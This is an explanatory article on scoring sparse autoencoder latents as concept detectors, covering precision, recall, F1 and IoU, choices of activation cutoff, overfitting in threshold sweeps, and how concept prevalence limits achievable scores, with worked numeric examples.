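# Matching sparse autoencoder latents to concepts with precision, recall and F1 thresholds

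## What it means to use a latent as a concept detector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can examine. The larger network may be a language model, an image model or a model of protein sequences. Each of its layers represents the input as a long list of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. It has one unit for each item in the dictionary, which measures how strongly that item is present. These units are called latents or, more loosely, "features".

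Training an SAE requires no labels, so its thousands or millions of latents are unnamed. To test whether one of them stands for a particular concept, such as French text or a metal-binding site in a protein, researchers often treat every latent as a yes/no detector and score it against a dataset in which people have marked where the concept occurs. They accept the best latent if its score is high enough.

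### What an SAE computes

Write x for the vector of activations that the larger network produces on some input. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, holds a weight vector w and an offset b for each latent, and computes the activation of latent i as

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

The latent stays at zero unless x lies far enough along the direction w_i. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction d_i per latent (this is the dictionary) and rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum, with c a constant vector:

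x ≈ c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Training lowers the reconstruction error while penalising activation, and the penalty drives most latents to zero on any one input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, but on average fewer than 300 were above zero on a given token (a word or piece of a word). Other designs produce zeros differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs, as defined in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), set to zero any value that does not exceed a threshold built into the SAE.

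Researchers ask whether a dictionary contains a given concept mostly because nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. They therefore judge SAEs by proxies, one of which is agreement with concepts that people can label. A dictionary can also lack a given concept. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE.

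A model can represent a concept without having a latent devoted to it. For example, one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The test described here would miss this, because it checks only whether a single latent tracks the concept.

### The matching procedure

The steps, in order:

1. Collect examples that carry a yes/no label for the concept. An example is whatever the labels attach to: a token, a whole text, an amino acid, an image, a position on a game board.
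2. Run the examples through the model and the SAE, and record every latent's activation on every example.
3. Choose an activation cutoff and count a latent as "on" wherever its activation exceeds it.
4. For each latent, count the true positives (TP: latent on, concept present), false positives (FP: on, absent), false negatives (FN: off, present) and true negatives (TN: off, absent).
5. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the counts.
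6. Take the latent with the highest F1 as the candidate for the concept.
7. Compare its F1 with the required score.
8. Score the same latent again, at the same cutoff, on examples that played no part in the choice.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied the whole procedure to ESM-2, a protein language model. They drew 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database, and converted the annotations into yes/no labels for individual amino acids. They used half the proteins for selection and half for testing. They rescaled each latent so that its largest activation was 1, tried five cutoffs between 0 and 0.8, and kept the cutoff with the best F1 for each latent-concept pair, counting recall by protein domain rather than by amino acid. Pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on the first half then had to exceed 0.5 again on the second. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating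 the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use a simpler version for images, in which a latent is on whenever its activation is above zero.

The eighth step matters because the search in step 6 covers enough latents to find some matches by luck. Simon and Zou had 10,240 latents per layer. If each latent had an independent 50% chance of firing on each of six labelled examples, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of producing any particular on/off pattern, so about 160 latents would match any given concept perfectly. Real datasets are far larger, which makes lucky matches less likely, but still possible. Klotz and colleagues found that even SAEs with random, untrained weights scored better as their dictionaries grew, because there were more candidates to choose from.

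Their remedy is to subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, which shows how well many random directions would do without any training. Testing on fresh examples addresses a slightly different problem by exposing latents that fit only the chance features of one sample.

### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as the set of examples to which it applies and a latent as the set of examples that activate it. Matching a latent to a concept then means measuring how well the two sets coincide. The true positives are the examples in both sets.

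precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the examples with the latent on that carry the concept. Recall is the share of the examples with the concept on which the latent is on. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The denominator of precision, TP + FP, is the number of examples on which the latent fires, and the denominator of recall, TP + FN, is the number that carry the concept. Substituting both gives a form that is easier to reason with:

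F1 = 2TP / (firing count + concept count)

A latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens in the dataset on which it fires, and a concept's prevalence is the fraction on which the concept is present. If a latent fires on 30 of 1,000 tokens and the concept is present on 50, the firing rate is 3% and the prevalence is 5%. If 20 tokens are in both sets, precision is 20/30, or 0.67, recall is 20/50, or 0.40, and F1 is 40/80, or 0.50.

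These formulas deliberately leave out true negatives because most concepts are absent from most examples. If a concept occurs in one example in a thousand, a latent that never fires has an accuracy of 99.9% but an F1 of zero.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With precision 1 and recall 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 and F1 is 0.18. This is useful because latents often score low on only one of the two. *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of latents that detect a word's first letter, chose F1 after finding that latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per input, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

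Without a labelled dataset, precision is also much easier to measure than recall, which is one reason to want such a dataset. A researcher can estimate precision by looking only at the inputs on which the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand such activations per latent for how well they fitted the proposed meaning. Estimating recall requires a fair sample of everything that carries the concept, whether or not the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues reported difficulty producing such a sample and left measuring recall to later work, apart from a basic check that their "Golden Gate Bridge" latent fired on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in several languages.

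Work on images often uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by everything that either set covers:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 and IoU always rank latents identically, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises whenever IoU rises. But the same threshold is not equivalent on both scores. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, and an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33.

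### A worked example with six animals

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example that can be checked by hand. The dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One latent fires only on the first three, so its firing count is 3. Judging from just six images, it appears to be a "pets" latent. We can score it against three concepts.

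| Concept | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision alone does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every picture that activates the latent contains an animal, so the broader concept also gets a perfect score. Recall alone gives "dog" a score of 1.00 because the latent is on for every dog, even though it also fires on the cat. Only F1 and IoU rank "pet" first.

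The same arithmetic looks reversed when the concept is fixed and the latents vary, as they usually do in a search. If the concept is "pet", a latent that fires only on the two dogs has precision 1.00 and recall 0.67, while a latent that fires on all six images has precision 0.50 and recall 1.00. So high precision with low recall indicates a latent narrower than the concept, and low precision with high recall indicates a broader one.

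In the original, Oikarinen and colleagues treat the latent's firing as the ground truth and the concept as the prediction, so their precision and recall are swapped relative to the definitions here. F1 and IoU are the same under either convention.

### Two different thresholds

Papers tend to call two different numbers in this procedure "the threshold". The activation cutoff is applied to each example to determine whether a latent is on, while the required score is applied once per candidate latent to determine whether it counts as a match. They are easy to confuse in Simon and Zou's study, which uses 0.5 for both. One of its five activation cutoffs is half of a latent's largest activation, and its required score is an F1 of 0.5.

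Changing the activation cutoff can change which images a latent flags, and therefore its F1, while changing the required F1 only affects which latents pass. Suppose the latent's activations on the six images were 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.

| Activation cutoff | Images on which the latent is on | F1 for "pet" | F1 for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dog, cat, dog, bear | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | dog, cat, dog | 1.00 | 0.80 |
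| 0.5 | dog, dog | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If we require an F1 of at least 0.75, the latent matches "pet" at all three cutoffs, but if we require 0.9, it matches only at the middle one. At a cutoff of 0.5, the same latent is a perfect dog detector, even though the SAE hasn't changed. Real latents can also match different concepts at different cutoffs. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. A reported F1 therefore means little without the cutoff, whether the researcher fixed it at zero or searched for the best value.

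### From concept to latent, and from latent to concept

So far the search has started from a concept and looked for its best latent, but it can also start from a latent and look for the concept that best describes it. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data whose true features are known, scores each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and averages the scores across latents.

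The two searches can give different answers. Suppose the six-image example has a second latent that fires only on the two dogs, and the dataset has labels for "dog" and "animal" but not "pet". Starting from "dog", the search returns the new latent, with an F1 of 1.00. Starting from the pets latent, it returns "dog", with an F1 of 0.80, ahead of "animal" at 0.67. The pets latent is therefore labeled "dog" because the dataset has no "pet" label. With an F1 threshold of 0.75, one concept has a matching latent, but two latents have a matching concept.

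The number of latents that match a concept can be much larger than the number of distinct concepts matched. For the same SAEs, Simon and Zou report up to 2,548 latents per layer with a strong match to some concept, and 143 distinct concepts matched. A reader who mistook the first figure for the second would overestimate the range of biology that the dictionary covers by more than tenfold.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a unit selected for one concept matches a different concept better, using artificial data with overlapping clusters as concepts. Each unit was either one latent or several that must fire together. The mismatch rate depended heavily on how the concepts nested. When a concept's learned region contained another whole concept, the unit's best match was a different concept in 83% of cases with ordinary SAEs and 80% with TopK SAEs. For concepts that sat inside another's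 region and contained none themselves, the rates were 2.5% and 4.8%.

### A match is a statistical association

A high F1 means that a latent's thresholded activations closely match the concept labels, but it does not establish what the latent responds to. Klotz and colleagues note that the latent may respond to a background cue or another property that accompanies the concept in the dataset. If the two nearly always occur together, the labels cannot be used to tell them apart. To check, they edit a single attribute of an image, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and see whether the matched latent switches on or off accordingly.

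Even a latent that passes such a check may have little effect on the model's later computation. Testing this requires changing the latent's value and measuring what happens downstream, which *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) says is needed for any causal claim. Observational scores are a poor substitute because they rank latents but, according to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), do not quantify how much a given edit should change the output.

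Templeton and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge, so in that case the latent does influence behaviour in line with its label. In another test, they gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off the active latents one at a time to measure each one's effect on the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most influential, although it ranked 70th by activation. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but one case is enough to show that how strongly a latent activates can be a poor guide to how much it influences the output.

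## Choosing the activation cutoff

In the six-image example, the same latent detected pets at one cutoff and dogs at another. Researchers set the cutoff in four main ways: they count any activation above zero, use a fixed fraction of the latent's maximum, keep a fixed top share of its activations, or try several values and keep the one with the best F1. A larger example shows where each rule goes wrong.

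### One latent at four cutoffs

Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept, and we divide one latent's activations by their maximum so that they range from 0 to 1.

| Latent is on above | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 410 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

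If the required F1 is 0.5, the latent passes at the two middle cutoffs and fails at the other two. Raising the cutoff can only reduce the set of tokens counted as active, so recall never rises. Precision rises in this example because the latent's stronger activations occur more often on tokens that match the concept.

### Any activation above zero

The simplest rule is to count a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero, which requires no tuning or labels. Klotz and colleagues and *SynthSAEBench* use this rule, as does *SPARC* (2025), a study of SAEs that span several models. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) uses nearly the same cutoff, 0.000001, for every latent in four kinds of SAE.

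The drawback is that even the faintest activation counts as a full detection. In the example, 370 of the 410 false positives lie below 0.2. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in real latents, which matched their labels less well as activation weakened. A "transit infrastructure" latent, for instance, activated weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. According to the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent is rated irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own scale.

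Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of weak activations that don't match a latent's label. If activation strength reflects the model's confidence, or if the latent responds weakly to related ideas, a higher cutoff will isolate the concept. If the label is slightly wrong, a higher cutoff may only hide the error. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

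### What "above zero" means in different SAEs

The amount of weak activity before any cutoff depends on the SAE's activation function. The basic design described earlier is a ReLU SAE, whose encoder sets only negative sums to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a toy latent whose sum is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. The ReLU keeps the low positive sums, which become false positives. Lowering the latent's offset would remove them, but it would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount.

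*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this to the SAE using the same number both as the threshold for whether the latent fires and as the baseline for measuring how strongly it fires. In the paper's toy case, reconstruction is most accurate when this number is zero, but the latent then fires half the time when the feature is absent.

In a JumpReLU SAE, the learned threshold τ_i for latent i determines only whether the latent fires, and a value above the threshold passes through unchanged. An active latent therefore always has a value above τ_i, and any cutoff between 0 and τ_i gives the same result. This makes "above zero" a cleaner rule for JumpReLU than for ReLU, but it may not give the best F1, because training sets τ_i to balance reconstruction against the number of active latents, not to match a human concept. By Rajamanoharan and colleagues' formula,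 the threshold settles where dropping an activation just above it would increase the reconstruction error by as much as it would reduce the sparsity penalty. Some JumpReLU latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret, although they made up fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000.

A TopK SAE has at most k active latents on each input (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes this as a threshold equal to the k-th largest activation, which varies by input. Suppose k is 2. A latent with a value of 3 is off if two others have values of 5 and 4, and on if the others have 1 and 0.5. A latent can therefore miss a concept because other things in the input activate other latents more strongly. A later cutoff cannot recover the concept, because the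 SAE has already set the latent's value to zero.

### A fraction of the maximum

Latents differ in scale, so an activation of 2 may be weak for one latent and close to the maximum for another. Simon and Zou put all latents on a common scale by dividing each latent's activations by its maximum.

But the maximum is unstable because a single odd token can set it, and it can only stay the same or rise with more data. Suppose the latent in the example has a maximum of 10, so a cutoff of 0.2 means an activation of 2. If a larger sample contains one token at 25, the same cutoff means an activation of 5, which was 0.5 on the old scale. On the original 10,000 tokens, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.61, although neither the SAE nor the rule has changed.

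### A top quantile

A quantile rule counts a latent as on for the fixed share of examples where it activates most strongly. Network Dissection, an early method for labelling the neurons of image models, uses the top 0.5%, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) explain in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. One outlier barely moves the cutoff, and rescaling the latent doesn't change which examples count as on.

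With a percentile cutoff, the researcher fixes the firing rate before looking at the concept, which can limit the scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept. The top 0.5% is 50 tokens, so recall cannot exceed 0.5, and even a perfect ranking gives an F1 of at most 2 × 50 / (50 + 100), or 0.67. The top 5% is 500 tokens, which caps precision at 0.2 and F1 at 0.33. If a latent is so sparse that it fires on only 0.1% of tokens, the boundary of its top 0.5% is zero, and the rule becomes the same as "above zero".

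In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) set the cutoff so that a chosen share of the tokens that carry the concept exceeds it. This requires labels, and it fixes token-level recall instead of the firing rate. They studied concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for concepts, and counted a concept as present in an image or text if at least one token exceeded the cutoff. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% of in-concept tokens exceeded it. A token-level recall of 10% would be poor if each token were scored separately, but here one token above the cutoff is enough to detect the concept. So the best cutoff depends on whether the labels apply to tokens or to whole inputs.

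SAE latents were the exception, with similar scores whichever share Goldberg and colleagues chose. They suggest that SAE training, which favours sparse activity, has already done much of the filtering.

### Sweeping for the best F1

A sweep scores the latent at several cutoffs and keeps the one with the highest F1. In this example, that cutoff is 0.2. This method adapts to the latent's scale and to how common the concept is, but the result depends on which cutoffs are tried. A sweep over 0, 0.5 and 0.8 would give the same latent an F1 of 0.61.

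Researchers also have to decide how widely each cutoff applies:

- One cutoff for all latents is easy to report, but in raw units it treats latents of different scales unequally.
- One cutoff per latent, such as JumpReLU's learned threshold, gives each latent a single set of examples on which it is on, so every concept competes to describe the same set.
- One cutoff per latent-concept pair, as in Simon and Zou's protein study, gives each pair its best chance. The same latent may then count as on for a token when the researcher scores it against one concept and off when scoring it against another.

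The last option also multiplies the number of candidates. With 10,240 latents and five cutoffs, each concept has 51,200 possible detectors.

### Why the best cutoff is half the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if scores are calibrated probabilities, F1 is highest when the examples called positive are those whose score is at least half the best attainable F1. Scores are calibrated when each score equals the fraction of examples with that score that carry the concept, so 30% of the examples with a score of 0.3 carry it.

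The reason follows from the form of F1 used earlier:

F1 = 2TP / (firing count + concept count)

Start from some cutoff with an F1 of F and lower it slightly, so that m more examples switch on. If a share p of them carry the concept, the new score is

(2TP + 2pm) / (firing count + concept count + m)

Switching on a group of m examples, a fraction p of which contain the concept, adds 2pm to the numerator of F1 and m to the denominator. This pulls F1 from its current value, F, towards 2p, the ratio of the added parts, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than F and falls if 2p is smaller. When F1 is at its maximum, F*, every group with p above F*/2 is therefore on and every group with p below F*/2 is off.

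A latent's activation is not a probability, but labelled data can supply one for each range of activation. These are the bins of the example:

| Activation | With concept | Without | Share with concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 10 | 9,490 | 0.001 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 370 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 35 | 38 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 2 | 0.94 |
| above 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best F1 is 0.73, so a bin stays in if the share of its tokens that have the concept is above half of that, or 0.36. The share is 0.48 in the bin from 0.2 to 0.5, which stays in, and 0.03 in the bin below it, which stays out. This agrees with the sweep. "More likely than not" is the wrong standard for F1 because it would exclude the 0.2 to 0.5 bin, which lowers F1 to 0.61.

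Lipton and colleagues' general theorem does not require calibrated scores. It compares the odds that an example with a given score is positive with the IoU of the best detector. In the worked example, the odds in the 0.2 to 0.5 bin are 35/38, or 0.92, and the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57. The odds are higher, so the bin again stays in.

The rule cannot replace a sweep, because nobody knows the best F1 in advance, but it explains some odd behaviour. F1 is never above 1, so the probability cutoff is never above 0.5. The cutoff also depends on the rest of the dataset. Lipton and colleagues describe an example with a probability of 0.1, which counts as positive if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other example has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the cutoff is about 1/3 and the same example counts as negative.

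Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extends the result to the F-beta score, which weights recall more heavily when beta is above 1 and precision when it is below. The best probability cutoff is the best F-beta divided by 1 + beta², so it is at most 0.2 for F2 and 0.8 for F0.5. Researchers who care most about precision should therefore sweep again with a score that favors it instead of reusing the best cutoff for F1.

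A sweep can find the best cutoff for a given latent, but it cannot make up for how the latent was trained. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows that choosing a threshold for an ordinary classifier can give a lower F1 than training the classifier with suitable penalties for misses and false alarms. SAE training uses no labels and no such penalties.

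### Latents that carry no information

Now suppose the score is unrelated to the concept. Lipton and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to call every example positive. If a examples carry the concept, b is their share of the dataset, and the detector picks c examples blindly, it expects to find c × b of them, so

expected F1 = 2cb / (a + c)

This F1 grows with c and reaches its maximum, 2b / (1 + b), when c covers the whole dataset. For the concept in the 10,000-token example, that maximum is only 0.02.

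This happened in their case study, where they trained a classifier to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set each term's cutoff to maximise its F1. "Humans" had a best F1 of 0.92 and a cutoff of 0.46. The classifier had almost no useful information for predicting "Platypus", which had a best F1 of about 0.0005 and a cutoff of half that. "Platypus" was one of several very rare terms that the classifier assigned to more than a third of the test articles.

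A sweep over an uninformative latent's activations has the same bias towards low cutoffs, although a grid that starts at zero cannot mark every token as positive. A poor F1 is therefore weak evidence of any match when the best cutoff is the lowest on the grid.

Fitting a cutoff can also help bad matches more than good ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The average F1 was 0.56 when they counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was above zero. They then fitted a weight and an offset to each neuron's activation, which amounts to choosing a cutoff and, if necessary, counting the neuron as on below it instead of above. This raised the average only to 0.60, but for neurons paired with descriptions at random it raised the average from 0.00 to 0.29.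 A random baseline therefore needs the same fitting as the real matches, or the comparison will make the real matches look better than they are.

### When stronger activation is not stronger evidence

Using a cutoff assumes that the concept becomes more likely as activation rises. The rule from Lipton and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it selects every activation level at which the odds of the concept are high enough, and those levels may form a band in the middle of the range.

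Suppose that 100 tokens carry a concept, and that a latent activates between 0.4 and 0.7 on 90 tokens, 70 of which carry it. Above 0.7, the latent responds to something else, activating on 155 tokens, only 5 of which carry the concept. A cutoff of 0.4 gives an F1 of 0.43, and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 0.04. Counting the latent as on only between 0.4 and 0.7 gives 0.74, but a sweep over cutoffs would miss this match because each cutoff also counts every activation above it.

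Several studies have found such bands in ordinary neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded language models' activations on labelled text and found that each concept's activations on a given neuron tend to form a bell-shaped cluster around their own average. When a Llama model processed news stories, the texts near the middle of neuron 2587's range were about business, while those near the top shifted towards science and technology, such as a report on demand for Oracle's databases. Suppressing a neuron only within one concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing it entirely, which suggests that the ranges matter to the model's computation as well as to the labels.

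Image models give similar results. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. La Rosa and colleagues looked for such cases systematically by dividing each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searching for the combination of up to three labelled concepts that best fitted each range. In ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, the lowest range was unspecialised in 93% of the neurons they examined, meaning that the search returned the same generic labels, often colours, as it does for an untrained network. The figure was 37% for the second range and about zero above that. This is a good reason to distrust "above zero" as a cutoff in networks that use ReLU.

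La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that about 85% matched unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and the fits were loose, with an average IoU of 0.09 in the highest range. Some neurons changed in a more orderly way. One responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Raising the cutoff for a neuron like this changes its match from a broad concept to a narrow one.

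All three studies examined ordinary neurons, whereas SAEs are meant to separate the concepts that neurons mix. Templeton and colleagues found that the activations of randomly chosen latents matched their descriptions better than neurons' activations did. The latents' weak activations were mostly vaguer or more loosely related to the concept, a pattern that a single cutoff handles well. Bands are therefore probably less common in SAEs, but a table of concept share by activation bin, like the one above, is an easy way to check.

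### Choosing on one split and scoring on another

A sweep over cutoffs picks the highest of several noisy scores, so the chosen score tends to be too high. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it when positives are rare.

A very high cutoff can make an unrelated latent appear to match a concept by chance. Suppose only 3 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept. An unrelated latent has a 3 in 10,000 chance that the token that activates it most strongly is one of them. If it is, a cutoff just below that token's activation gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. Among 10,240 unrelated latents, about three would reach this score by chance. On new tokens, the same latents at the same cutoffs would score close to zero.

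More data slowly reduces the risk of choosing the wrong cutoff. Lipton and colleagues find that, for an uninformative score, the single-token cutoff keeps a constant chance of beating the correct cutoff until the dataset has roughly 1/b² examples, where b is the share of examples that carry the concept. That is about 10,000 examples for a concept on 1% of them, and about a million for a concept on 0.1%.

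The last step of the matching procedure, scoring on fresh examples, also exposes these lucky cutoffs if the researcher has already fixed the cutoff on the first part of the data. Goldberg and colleagues do this with their concept vectors. If the cutoff is a fraction of the maximum, the maximum must also come from the first part, because recomputing it on the second would change the cutoff and therefore test a slightly different detector.

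### What binarizing discards

After a cutoff converts activations to on or off, a token whose activation barely exceeds it counts as much as the token with the strongest activation in the dataset. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures the difference this makes with two versions of purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to their most common class. One version counts every image equally, and the other weights each image by the latent's activation on it.

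In the 10,000-token example, 18% of the tokens with activations above zero carry the concept, but these tokens account for 47% of the total activation, assuming each token's activation is at the middle of its bin. Metrics that use the full ranking of activations don't require a cutoff.

Raising the cutoff removes weak activations, but these may still affect the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Templeton and colleagues give weak activations less importance on the grounds that the largest have the most impact on behaviour. This is compatible with the ResNet-50 result, because the images in the top 0.2% averaged over seven times the mean effect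 but were too few to make up much of the total. In the 10,000-token example, a cutoff of 0.5 gives the latent almost perfect precision, but only by counting it as inactive on 453 of the 500 tokens where it fires.

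## How class balance and concept density limit the score

Even at the best cutoff, a latent's F1 depends on how common the concept is in the dataset, so the same latent can pass the F1 threshold on one dataset and fail on another. A latent that fires much more or much less often than the concept occurs can't reach a high F1.

### How prevalence changes precision

Let p be the prevalence of the concept, r the latent's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of examples without the concept on which the latent is on. True positives then make up a share pr of the dataset. The examples without the concept make up 1 − p, and the latent is on for a share f of them, so false positives make up (1 − p)f. Precision is therefore

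precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Recall looks only at examples with the concept, and f only at examples without it. As Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, points out, changing the mix of the two therefore leaves both rates alone and moves only precision. Substituting into F1 gives

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

Take a latent with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and score it on three datasets of 100,000 tokens each.

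| Prevalence | TP | FP | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The latent is the same in every row, and only the dataset differs. At a prevalence of 0.001, there are 999 tokens without the concept for every token with it, so a 1% error rate on those tokens produces eleven false alarms for each correct detection.

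Solving the formula for f, the false positive rate, shows that a latent with a recall of 0.9 reaches an F1 of 0.5 only if f is at most 1.7p / (1 − p), where p is the fraction of tokens with the concept. The latent can therefore fire on up to 1.7% of the other tokens when the concept occurs once in a hundred tokens, but on only 0.017% when it occurs once in ten thousand.

### What a balanced test set lets through

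Researchers often build test sets in which half the examples carry the concept, because a random sample can lack positives or negatives. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a latent that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, in response to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would look perfect. For a latent that fires on nearly every token, the sample contains no negatives.

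Balancing the classes solves this, but the resulting F1 describes data in which half the examples contain the concept. On such data, a latent with a recall of 0.9 passes an F1 threshold of 0.5 however many false positives it has, because it scores 0.62 even if it fires on every example without the concept. A threshold of 0.8 still allows a false-positive rate of up to 35%. At a prevalence of 0.01, a latent with that false-positive rate and the same recall would score 0.05.

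Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, measured a drop of this kind in an ordinary classifier that predicted whether one person was advised by another. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A model trained on balanced data scored 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on the original data, which had 24 negatives for each positive.

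Part of that drop comes from the scale itself. A detector can't have more false positives than the dataset has negatives, so every level of recall has a minimum precision, which Boyd and colleagues derive as pr / (1 − p + pr), where p is prevalence and r is recall. In their example of 100 positives and 200 negatives, a precision of 0.2 is impossible once recall exceeds 0.5. Every detector gets the area below this minimum as part of its score. By their formula, that area is 0.31 at a prevalence of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.04, and this difference accounts for more than half of the drop.

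### Recomputing the score for another prevalence

A researcher who has a balanced test set can still estimate the score on natural data. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by weighting the false positives. If p is the prevalence in the test set and p₀ is the prevalence of interest,

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

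Suppose the test set has 500 tokens with the concept and 500 without, and the latent from the table produces 450 true positives and 5 false positives. For a reference prevalence of 0.001, w is 999, so the 5 false positives count as 4,995. The adjusted precision is 450 / (450 + 4,995), or 0.08. Recall stays at 0.90, so F1 is 0.15, as in the table.

The formula works well in practice. On a set of credit-card transactions with 0.17% fraud, Siblini and colleagues found that it gave very similar results to the slower method of randomly discarding examples until the dataset has the desired ratio. Williams used a balanced test to predict a classifier's precision-recall curve at a ratio of one positive to ten negatives, and the prediction agreed well with the measured curve.

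The adjustment assumes that the test negatives are a fair sample of negatives in the natural data. If a researcher picked only near misses, or only texts on unrelated subjects, the measured false positive rate f won't match the rate in natural data. The test set also needs enough negatives to measure f accurately. If the latent had produced no false positives on the 500 negatives, the adjusted precision would be 1. But zero errors in 500 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, so precision could be as low as 0.13 at a prevalence of 0.001. For a rare concept, it is better to keep every positive and collect many more negatives than to balance the two.

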